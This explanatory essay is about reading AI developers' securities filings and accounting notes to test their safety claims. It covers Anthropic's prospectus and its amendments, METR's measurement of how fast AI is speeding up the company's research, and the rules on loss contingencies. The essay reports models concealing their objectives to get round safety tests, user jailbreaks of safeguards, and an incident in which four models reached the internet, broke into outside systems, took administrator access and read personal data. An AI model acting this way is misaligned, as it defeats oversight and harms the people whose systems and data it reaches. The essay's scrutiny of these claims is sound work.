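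The majority also compared each warning with exactly what had happened. Facebook's admission that hacking had "occurred on our systems in the past" did not protect it, because Cambridge Analytica had not hacked anything. The shareholders lost their claims over the warnings about security breaches for the same reason. Readers of AI filings need the same precision, because a developer's admission that users have used prompts to bypass its models' safeguards does not reveal whether anyone has stolen a model.

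The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal in June 2024 and heard argument on 6 November. Sixteen days later it dismissed the appeal in one sentence, as "improvidently granted" (*Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank*, 2024). Even the more conservative justices had seemed sceptical of Facebook's arguments, according to *Justices dismiss Facebook-Cambridge Analytica data breach dispute* (Mann, 2024). The dismissal left the Ninth Circuit's decision standing and sent the case back to the lower courts, but it created no national rule. In 2015 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had ruled against investors in the restaurant company Yum! Brands, reasoning that a warning about future harm would not usually mislead a reasonable investor about a company's present condition. Alston & Bird (2026) wrote in August that the courts had still not settled the question.

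In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue the toy maker Funko over its warnings about managing inventory, because the problems had already materialised, as Davis Polk explains. But investors can still lose there. In July the Ninth Circuit (2026) considered a pension fund's claim that the solar company SunPower had published fraudulent risk factors in August and November 2021. Alston & Bird see that decision as part of a stricter approach, in which investors must do more than show that a risk eventually came true.

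A reader who suspects that a company described a risk as hypothetical after it had already occurred needs three dates: when the event happened, when the company learned of it, and when it filed the warning. The second is usually the hardest to find. In the Google+ case, that date came from an internal memo obtained by a newspaper.

A week after the Alphabet decision, Morrison & Foerster's *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures* responded to these rulings by advising companies to consider adding a disclaimer that the risks they list may already have happened. The disclaimer may protect the company, but it makes the filing less useful, because "could" no longer suggests that a risk has yet to happen. Readers should therefore check a filing for this disclaimer before drawing conclusions from its tense.

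### How companies write about AI

The Maastricht study shows how common vague AI warnings are. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 companies filed for 2020 to 2024. They searched the reports for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot", and found about 50,700 different sentences about AI. To check for irrelevant matches, they read 385 at random and found only two that had nothing to do with AI.

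The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in the reports for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024. Only about a quarter mentioned AI in the 2024 section describing their business, and 26% of all companies named it as a risk without mentioning it as part of their business. Some of these companies may have had good reason to worry about competitors or criminals using AI. But one sentence was enough for a company to count, and the average in 2024 was 2.7 different sentences per company. The rise shows that more companies thought they should mention AI risk, but it doesn't show how many had assessed it.

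Two of the researchers labelled 444 sentences from the 2024 reports of 50 companies to find out what the warnings contained. The companies were the 10 largest US technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had just named AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. The warnings were mostly about legal and competitive risks. The large technology companies averaged 17 sentences about legal risks, 11 about competition and 8 about harms to society, with some sentences counted more than once.

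The researchers judged that many of the sentences were generic or said little about how the company was reducing the risk. This finding is less solid than their others because they read only a small sample and did not measure how much of the text was boilerplate. It matches what they report about cybersecurity, which companies wrote more about after the SEC issued guidance, though scholars still disagree about whether the disclosures improved.

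### Whether investors learn from risk factors

Accounting researchers have found that how well risk factors inform investors depends partly on how specific they are. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), John Campbell and colleagues found that riskier companies disclosed more risk factors, and that the market's assessment of a company's risk and value reflected its disclosures. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured specificity by using software to count names, places, dates and amounts relative to the length of each section. They found that markets reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors, and that analysts assessed the risks of those companies better.

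In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (2019), however, Anne Beatty and colleagues found that markets reacted less to new risk factors after the 2008 financial crisis than before it. This would make sense if companies had begun adding warnings mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

All this research concerns ordinary business risks, which investors have long experience in pricing. A market reaction also shows only that some investors learned something new from the text. In 2018 Alphabet's investors learned about the Google+ bug from a newspaper, after the company had told them in two quarterly reports that nothing material had changed.

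### Anthropic's risk section

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's roughly 300-page prospectus. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite an average of about 13 pages on risk in large companies' annual reports, but a prospectus is usually more detailed. Length is also a poor guide to content. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the whole document for his blog, complains that much of it is repeated many times.

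The risk factors are more unusual in content than in length. Anthropic tells investors that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers fail to take proper precautions, and that people inside the company share this concern. It expects AI to act with less and less human supervision, and warns that such systems might cause harm on their own because of mistakes in their goals or a tendency to preserve themselves. It also warns that losses from a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover.

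The most useful passages for checking safety claims are those where Anthropic describes something already true. ABC News and Nolan quote or report all the statements below.

| Statement in the prospectus | What Anthropic presents as already true | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" | Safeguards have failed | When, how often and with what result |
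| Its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people make chemical or biological weapons | The abilities exist | Which models, in which tests, and how much they would help |
| Its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives | The models have changed in this way | Which techniques, and how often they fail |
| Its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline as a result" | Nothing yet | How accurate the measurements are now |
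| Its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and do more and more of its safety research | It relies on them for this work | What share |
| AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | Nothing yet | Whether a model has already done so on a smaller scale |

The third and fourth statements are related. An aligned model has the goals and behaviour its developers intend, and developers check this largely by watching how it behaves in tests. If a model hides its objectives, a good result may mean that it is safe or that it behaved well because it was being tested. Anthropic is therefore warning investors that the evidence behind some of its safety claims could weaken as its models improve, which a company has little commercial reason to disclose voluntarily.

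None of the statements in the table contains a date or a number, so they fail half of the test for specific disclosure. They do well on the other half because very few other companies could truthfully make the same statements, such as that their most capable models might help people make biological weapons.

### Comparison with the larger companies

The Maastricht researchers read the 2024 reports of ten technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. None of the 50 companies in the full sample mentioned dangerous AI capabilities. The large technology companies tended to attribute harm to others, such as customers who misuse a model or suppliers of faulty data, and seldom discussed their own part in building the models. Meta, for example, warned that it might not have "insight into, or control over" what third parties do with its AI. Anthropic warns about misuse as well, but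 it also describes dangers that come from the models themselves.

Timing may explain part of the contrast, since Anthropic published its prospectus well over a year after those reports, when models could do much more. Company size is another factor, since the same danger matters far less to Alphabet's finances than to Anthropic's. The closest match is SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus, because SpaceX also develops large models and was also selling shares to the public for the first time. Only the passages about AI are comparable, though, since SpaceX's prospectus also covers rockets and satellites.

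### Candour or self-protection

Nolan calls Anthropic's warnings perhaps the wildest ever from a company preparing to go public, but does not find them surprising. Anthropic has talked about these dangers for years, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. If its managers believe this, leaving the risk out of the prospectus would have been odd and possibly misleading.

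The less flattering explanation is that warnings help protect companies from lawsuits. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, complained in February 2026 that companies feel obliged to list nearly every conceivable problem "to guard against hindsight litigation", as Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026) reports. He has suggested a safe harbor for risk factors, which Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* describes as still only an idea. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler tells its clients that well-drafted risk factors are important in defending them in court. If one of Anthropic's models caused a disaster, the company could tell shareholders that it had warned them. Warnings are especially valuable to Anthropic because its only defense for the forecasts in its prospectus is "bespeaks caution", which depends on them.

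Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was not candid enough. He says the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He also thinks it understates how much it would give up for safety, which an investor might want to know.

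The wording supports him on at least one point. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised" about existential risk by people inside and outside the company. The phrase does not reveal who raised them, how many people agree or whether the board does. An investor who read only that sentence would not guess that the chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and Item 105 did not require Anthropic to include his estimate.

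It is hard to tell whether a company wrote a risk factor to be candid or to protect itself, because it can write the same sentence for either reason. "Have been and may in the future again be circumvented" is a frank admission, but a careful lawyer would also write it after the Alphabet and Facebook rulings. For someone checking a safety claim, the motive matters less than whether the sentence states a fact. Anthropic has now told investors, in a document it can be sued over, that its safeguards have failed before and that its models are getting better at hiding their objectives. If it later publishes reassuring test results, readers can ask how it ruled out the possibility that the models were hiding their objectives during the tests.

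## Comparing a filing with its earlier versions and outside evidence

Anyone can compare the public versions of a registration statement to see which sentences the company's managers and lawyers thought they had to correct. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic twice rewrote a paragraph about whether AI was sharply accelerating the company's research. Both rewrites came within fifteen days of the original, and an outside evaluator published its own findings between the two.

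### The threshold

In its July policy, Anthropic says it watches for this acceleration because AI that speeds up AI research could make every other danger in the policy, such as help with building weapons, "develop very quickly".

The policy gives two ways to cross the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they normally would in two. Anthropic must "observe or expect" this doubling. The new pace must be twice both what the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it ever kept up without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend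 must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic can act earlier because expectations count. Test scores for a new model reflect research that staff finished earlier, so a company that waited for the scores would notice an acceleration late. But outsiders have more trouble checking expectations, because they can compare a measurement with other measurements but have to wait to see whether a forecast comes true.

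### One paragraph in three filings

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the paragraph through the original prospectus and its first two amendments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) also quotes the language Anthropic added on 2 November.

| Subject | 26 October | 2 November | 10 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing an acceleration | Anthropic may not notice one until afterwards | It has also failed to notice one in the past | Same admission |
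| The doubling threshold | No warning that it was close | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it | Anthropic has determined that it has met it |

Anthropic originally warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration in our rate of development" until afterward. A week later, the company admitted that this had already happened. The October wording therefore seems to have described a past event as a hypothetical risk, and Anthropic corrected it before selling any shares. The admission, as Zinner quotes it, does not specify which acceleration the company missed, but it was most likely the speed-up of late 2025.

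Anthropic based its 10 November determination on its expectations for future models and its overall pace of progress, not on observations of current models. It also deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The day before, the system card for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that Anthropic did not believe the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The determination and the system card can both be true, because theelevated concern is about the company's expected progress and the system card is about one model.

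People who followed only Anthropic's safety publications could easily have missed the determination. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest entry was the August risk report. Investors could read the determination in the prospectus, but not the forecast behind it. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

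The determination looks like an admission against Anthropic's interest, but it is also good news for some investors. In Mowshowitz's reading, the October prospectus presents AI that improves AI as the company's core business plan and warns that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A buyer of shares could take the new paragraph as evidence that the plan is working. Anthropic therefore had reasons both to exaggerate the acceleration and to play it down.

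### Other changes between the versions

A simple text comparison of the two amendments shows many differences that don't change the meaning. On 29 September the US president signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order did not bind Anthropic, but the company replaced the terms in much of its 10 November version and added a note that it uses all four interchangeably. The Chinese journalist 梁 (2026), in *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了*, found that the company had left the old terms in many places. A search for "AI" in the new version will miss the passages where the term was replaced.

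In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned that AI systems could take harmful actions independently, but did not say whether one already had. On 10 November, it moved the risk of misbehaving models to the top of the risk factors and described real incidents. During a third party's cybersecurity tests, a configuration error had connected the models to the public internet, and four of them broke into outside systems over runs of about 10 to 34 hours. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic added that its investigation had found no sign of models working together or trying to escape oversight.

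The final version matters most in court because Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took effect. Anthropic filed Amendment No. 3 on 17 November with the same number of shares and price range on the cover as a week earlier, but the risk factors could still have changed. Anthropic had rewritten the acceleration paragraph in both earlier amendments, so anyone who relies on that paragraph would need to compare it again in Amendment No. 3 and in the final prospectus.

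### The August risk report

Anthropic had estimated the acceleration long before it filed the prospectus. It published a risk report on 14 August covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, the company wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had since become a key reason the faster trend continued.

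METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how that version differs from the public one. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a factor just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

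The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny. In the policy's example, AI normally improves ninefold in a year, so a pace *r* times as fast produces a 9^*r*-fold improvement, which is about 76-fold at 1.97 and 81-fold at 2. "Less than a factor of 2" is true of 1.97 but also of 1.2, and a reader of the public report could not tell which was closer to the actual figure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

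In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible, though not most likely, that the company had already crossed its threshold by 15 July. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by then.

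METR (2026) had raised a similar problem in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size, questions and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had cited, and objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate research. Six months later, Anthropic told investors that it expected this kind of acceleration.

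### METR's own measurement

METR published a second report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

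Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Scores on this index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (METR's 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8).

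That interval allows for errors in each model's score, but not for METR's choice of models or its assumptions about how difficult the tests are. Other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores indicated, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

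The policy also requires a slightly different comparison from the one behind the 1.9. Anthropic must compare its current pace with its fastest sustained progress without much help from AI, while METR compared it with the average over a fixed period. Brinsa points out that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. The published evidence makes a doubling plausible but does not prove it.

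The cause of the acceleration also matters, because a speed-up from buying more computers would not count. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

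Outsiders could not have made this measurement from released models alone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that with only the public models, someone could argue that Anthropic made one jump with its Mythos model and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Mowshowitz also found lower estimates in Anthropic's own system cards, at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 card from about six weeks earlier and about 1.7 in a card for a Haiku model.

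Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's reports, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could say that a redaction mattered and could often describe roughly what it covered. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, on which Anthropic based its determination five days later. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that they left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

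METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but its data came from Anthropic. Its agreement with the company is therefore good evidence that Anthropic interpreted its own numbers correctly, but weaker evidence that those numbers were right or complete.

### Who disclosed what first

Anthropic was the first to disclose that it might soon meet the threshold. It did so in the 2 November amendment, three days before METR published anything about the acceleration. In the same amendment, Anthropic admitted that it had missed an acceleration in the past. METR was the first to publish the 1.97 figure, the doubts in the private risk report, and a detailed estimate with its uncertainty.

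On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, concluded from METR's public report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic announced its own judgement four days later.

The dates rule out METR's published reports as the reason for the 2 November wording. But Anthropic had been supplying METR with data since August and must have seen METR's findings before publication in order to redact them, so private discussions could have influenced either amendment. Anthropic may also have had newer results, or its lawyers may have worried about liability for an outdated warning. SEC staff could have asked about the paragraph, in which case their letters may show it. Rijo sees the 2 November amendment mainly as an update to include third-quarter accounts, which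 would have given the company an occasion to revise other passages too.

The stock offering seems to have affected where and how quickly the news came out. A company has a strong reason to correct a pending registration statement before the shares go on sale, and Anthropic filed three versions of this paragraph in just over two weeks. That pressure ended with the offering. If Anthropic changes its mind about the acceleration in January 2027, no event on the Form 8-K list specifically covers it, and the first 10-K is not due until the end of March. An answer should come sooner, because Anthropic's own policy commits it to a new risk report within six months of the last one, or by mid-February.

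In the policy, Anthropic plans several measures for this threshold, including logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also plans to do ambitious security research and to test its safeguards well enough to find more weaknesses than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme do. On 10 November it wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Readers should be able to check in the next risk report which of these measures it has put in place.

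### Code, working speed and progress

The prospectus also describes how Anthropic works, and this description can serve as a second check. The company told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code, and that its use of AI "has already been accelerating our research and development". In the August risk report, it had said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of newly merged production code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

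Anthropic has published a more precise figure outside its filings. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Employees also estimated, in informal Slack polls, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. These numbers measure different things, so they can differ from a doubling without contradicting it.

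| Figure | What increased | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 times | Employees' own estimate of their working speed, October 2026 | Working without the best internal model |
| 8 times | Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| 1.97 times | One leading indicator in the private risk report | Baseline pace of progress |
| 1.9 times | Growth in combined test scores since October 2025 | March 2024 to October 2025 |

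Cotra explains why researchers must speed up much more than overall progress does. The policy's own example illustrates her argument, with computing power and algorithmic efficiency each tripling in a year for a ninefold improvement. To make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement, while computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient (3 × 27 = 81). That is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year, since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3.

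Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour if the computing power for experiments stays the same. Tripling the rate then takes nine times as much labour. Because she is unsure about the inputs, she gives a range of four to nine times. She then raises it to perhaps ten, because researchers use up the easier ideas faster and each new one takes more work. This is close to the 12 times that employees reported, although METR treated their answers as very loose evidence.

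Under the same model, an eightfold rise in merged code could fit either a near-doubling of the rate of overall progress or an acceleration well below the threshold. If all research labour had grown eightfold along with the code, the rate of discovery would be about 2.8 times normal (the square root of 8), and overall progress about 1.9 times normal. If coding is only half of research and the other half has not grown, eight times as much code amounts to about 2.8 times as much labour, and overall progress is about 1.3 times normal.

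Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, assumes that each new line of code is as good and as concise as the old ones. Under standard economic models, the figure would then mean that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output (Kwa 2026). He notes that colleagues disagree with him. If AI writes longer code for the same task, the true effect is smaller. Even if Kwa is right, doubling researchers' output is not the same as doubling progress, as Anthropic stresses in its policy.

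Figures like these show that Anthropic relies heavily on its models, which matters if those models could sabotage or mislead its research. But because the figures measure activity, they do not show whether the research produced better models. A company could raise its code count by accepting longer programs, and an experiment set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run and then fail.

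### What other companies' filings reveal

An outsider who doubts METR's finding about training compute could look to Anthropic's suppliers for some evidence of how much computing power the company uses. SpaceX disclosed the $1.25 billion-a-month contract in May, five months before Anthropic published its prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) reports that the contract bought exclusive use of a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of power.

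Anthropic's own filings give much larger totals. By 2 November it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, and eight days later the total was $900.9 billion. It also bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts in the third quarter. These amounts cover purchases for every purpose, including serving customers, so a jump in spending does not necessarily mean that training has grown. A supplier's description of a particular site gives a number of chips and a starting point for estimating what they could do.

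A company with significant influence over another, but not control, generally reports its share of the other's profit or loss in its own accounts. Under this rule, Microsoft disclosed that its stake in OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in one quarter. Dividing that figure by Microsoft's ownership share gives a rough estimate of OpenAI's whole loss. If the share had been a quarter, OpenAI would have lost about $12.4 billion, before adjusting for tax.

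Other investors report changes in the value of their shares. Smalera cites a Fortune report that about half of the recent AI profit gains at Google and Amazon came from marking up their stakes in Anthropic. Those markups show what buyers would pay for Anthropic's shares but little about how the company operates.

According to 梁, the 10 November amendment shows that seven companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the public offering: Google and Nvidia ($10 billion each), AMD ($2.5 billion), Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft ($1 billion each), and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC ($0.5 billion). All seven publish accounts that could be compared with Anthropic's filing, and several also sell Anthropic chips or computing power.

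Their filings will not all be equally informative, because each company discloses only what is material to itself. A $1 billion stake is minor for Microsoft, while Anthropic's rent could make up about half of the revenue in SpaceX's AI segment. The best source is often a supplier that depends heavily on the developer.

These filings can help check claims about money or hardware. If a developer announced that it was slowing down its training, a large new chip order in a supplier's accounts would at least give readers a reason to question the announcement. A supplier has no reason to report how the models behave, and probably does not know.

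### Spending on safety

Spending on safety would be one of the most useful numbers to outsiders, because a company that calls safety a top priority should be paying for it. US accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development spending, but not to separate work on making models safer from work on making them more capable. The ten notable changes that 梁 lists in Anthropic's second amendment include computing commitments, donated shares and executives' severance terms, but no figure for safety spending.

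Anthropic did tell investors about another unusual expense, the $2.0 billion it recorded in the third quarter for a programme that matches employees' donations. It named this as one of the two main reasons it had gone from an operating profit to a loss. Anthropic would probably give a similar explanation if safety spending changed its results that much, but it can include a smaller amount in the research total without mentioning it separately.

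A developer that volunteered a figure for safety spending would also need to define what it counted. Filters that block questions about weapons clearly count, but research into how models work can make them both safer and more useful, so a developer could include all of it or none. Anthropic's total research spending cannot settle Mowshowitz's complaint that the company understates what it would give up for safety, because that total could include a large safety budget or a very small one.

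## Reading the note on possible losses

A company can describe a danger in its risk factors without estimating how likely it is. But in the note to its accounts that covers loss contingencies, usually headed "Commitments and Contingencies", managers have to judge how likely each loss is before deciding what to write. An outside auditor checks their judgement once a year.

US companies follow a rule called ASC 450-20, written by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets US accounting standards. The rule covers existing conditions that may cause a loss, depending on future events. This includes a lawsuit over something a chatbot told a customer last year, but not the chance that next year's model will do harm, because nothing has happened yet that could make the company owe anyone money.

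### The US rule step by step

Managers first ask whether a loss is "probable", which the rule defines as likely to occur. FASB has never attached a percentage to the word. Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments*, a guide for accountants that reproduces the rule, puts the threshold at 70% or more. "Remote" means the chance is slight, which companies in practice take to be 10% or less. Everything in between is "reasonably possible", so a company can use that term for both an 11% chance and a 69% chance.

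If the loss is probable and managers can reasonably estimate it, the company makes an accrual, which means it subtracts the expected loss from its profit now and shows a liability on its balance sheet. It doesn't have to set any cash aside. If the loss is probable but managers can't reasonably estimate it, or if it is only reasonably possible, the company describes it in the note without reducing its profit.

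| Likelihood | If the company can estimate the loss | If it cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probable | Accrue the loss, describe it, and disclose any further loss that is reasonably possible | Describe it and state that no estimate is possible |
| Reasonably possible | Describe it and give the possible loss or a range | Describe it and state that no estimate is possible |
| Remote | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

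Managers can often estimate a loss only as a range. If one amount in the range is a better estimate than the others, the company accrues that amount. Otherwise it accrues the minimum. In one of FASB's examples, a company has lost a trial and expects to pay between $3 million and $9 million, with no amount more likely than another. It accrues $3 million and discloses that it could lose up to $6 million more.

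An offer to settle normally sets that minimum. Deloitte gives the example of a medical device maker that offers $10 million to end an injury suit. The company has to accrue at least $10 million, even if it thinks the plaintiff will refuse, because the offer shows what the company is willing to pay. Withdrawing the offer generally doesn't change this. When an accrual appears for an old lawsuit, the company may have started to negotiate.

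The rule is more lenient about claims that nobody has made. If no potential claimant has shown awareness of a possible claim, the company has to include it in the note only if someone will probably make the claim and the company has at least a reasonable possibility of losing. Managers make both judgements, often about events that only they know about.

Companies are not allowed to accrue for general business risks or for accidents that have not happened. A company with a fleet of vehicles can predict fairly well how much damage its drivers will do next year, but it can record the cost of an accident only after the accident happens. It also does not have to disclose that it is uninsured.

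### Why companies seldom give a number

The people suing a company can read its accounts. If a developer disclosed that it had accrued $400 million for a particular lawsuit, the plaintiffs would have little reason to settle for less. The developer's lawyers will therefore prefer a general description and a statement that the developer cannot estimate the loss.

FASB's model disclosure shows how little a company may reveal. In the example, a competitor sues a company over a patent and claims $200 million. The company has offered $5 million and the competitor has asked for $35 million. The company now expects to pay between $10 million and $35 million, and accrues $10 million. It writes in its note that it has good defences and could lose up to $25 million more than it has accrued. It gives neither the accrual nor the size of the claim, so a reader cannot work out the $35 million total.

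Companies must generally describe what an accrual is for, but they must give the amount only where leaving it out would make the accounts misleading. Even if a company announces that it will defend itself vigorously, its managers must still assess the chance of losing, taking into account their lawyers' opinions, earlier court decisions and the company's record in similar cases.

SEC staff have complained for years about how companies apply the rule. In a 2004 speech quoted by Deloitte, Scott Taub, then the SEC's deputy chief accountant, found it "somewhat surprising how often 'zero' is the recorded loss" until a company announces a large settlement. He added that readers should normally have heard about a problem before a company makes a large accrual for something that happened years earlier.

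A missing accrual is therefore weak evidence that a developer expects to win. A new accrual is more informative, because the company must have decided that a loss is probable. But it may have decided to settle because a trial would be expensive or embarrassing, not because the plaintiffs were right about its model.

### How the international rule differs

Companies in many other countries use standards set by the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Hong Kong's standards closely follow the IASB's, which therefore matter for the Chinese developers listed there, such as Zhipu and MiniMax. The IASB's equivalent of ASC 450-20 is *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (IAS 37).

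IAS 37 defines "probable" as more likely than not. A developer with a 60% chance of losing a lawsuit would normally record a liability under IAS 37, but under US rules it would probably only describe the suit. A company can leave out remote losses under either rule.

Under IAS 37, a company that faces a continuous range of equally likely losses records the midpoint instead of the minimum. This rule is in a paragraph about large numbers of similar items, such as product warranties. For a single obligation, the next paragraph suggests using the most likely outcome and adjusting it if the other outcomes are mostly higher or lower. An accountant could therefore dispute using the midpoint for a single lawsuit, but it is the natural choice if no outcome is more likely than another.

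IAS 37 also allows a company, in "extremely rare cases", to withhold information that would seriously prejudice its position in a dispute. The company must still describe the general nature of the dispute and disclose that it has withheld information and why. ASC 450-20 has no such exemption, but a US company can get a similar result by writing that it cannot estimate the loss. The reader then can't tell whether the company has no estimate or does not want to share it.

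For each class of recorded liability, a company reporting under IAS 37 publishes the opening and closing balances, the amounts it added and used, and the amounts it reversed because it no longer needed them. Repeated large reversals would suggest that managers had been too pessimistic, while repeated top-ups would suggest that they had been too optimistic. But a company can combine similar disputes in one class, so the figures may not show what it expects from a particular lawsuit.

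Another difference is that, under IAS 37, a company can have an obligation because its published policy or specific statement led others to expect it to pay, even if no law requires it to. Suppose a developer promises to compensate anyone whose files its AI agents delete by mistake. Once an agent deletes some files, the developer may have to record the expected payments. A promise to build better safeguards does not have this effect, because the company could still change its plans. In an IASB example, a company that needs to fit smoke filters in its factory does not record the cost in advance, because it could avoid that cost by operating the factory differently.

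The IASB (2026) is still working on amendments to IAS 37 that it proposed in November 2024. At its meeting on 18 November 2026, it made tentative decisions about government levies and how companies would switch to the new rules, but none about how likely a loss must be before a company records it.

### Three cases with numbers

The figures in these cases are invented. In the first, a developer expects to lose a lawsuit and pay between $1 billion and $3 billion, with every amount in that range equally likely. In the second, ten people injured after following a chatbot's advice sue for $50 million each, and the developer's lawyers think each has a 40% chance of winning. In the third, a model already on the market has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe that would cost its developer $200 billion.

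| Case | Average expected loss | US rules | IAS 37 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawsuit costing $1 billion to $3 billion | $2 billion | Accrue $1 billion and disclose up to $2 billion more | Record $2 billion, if the midpoint applies |
| Ten injury suits for $50 million each | $200 million | Accrue nothing and disclose a possible loss of up to $500 million | Usually the same |
| 1% yearly chance of a $200 billion catastrophe | $2 billion a year | Nothing | Nothing |

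In the first case, the choice of rule changes the developer's reported profit by $1 billion, although the lawsuit and the lawyers' advice are the same.

In the second, a 40% chance of loss is more than remote but less than probable under either rule. The developer describes the suits but doesn't deduct anything from its profit, even though its expected loss is $200 million (10 × 40% × $50 million). The treatment could change under IAS 37 if the developer assessed the suits as a group. If they were independent, the chance of losing at least one would be 1 − 0.6^10, about 99.4%, and the developer would record the $200 million. But IAS 37's examples of such groups are warranties and similar contracts, not contested lawsuits. The suits might also all depend on one legal question. The developer would then win or lose them together, and the chance of a loss would still be 40%.

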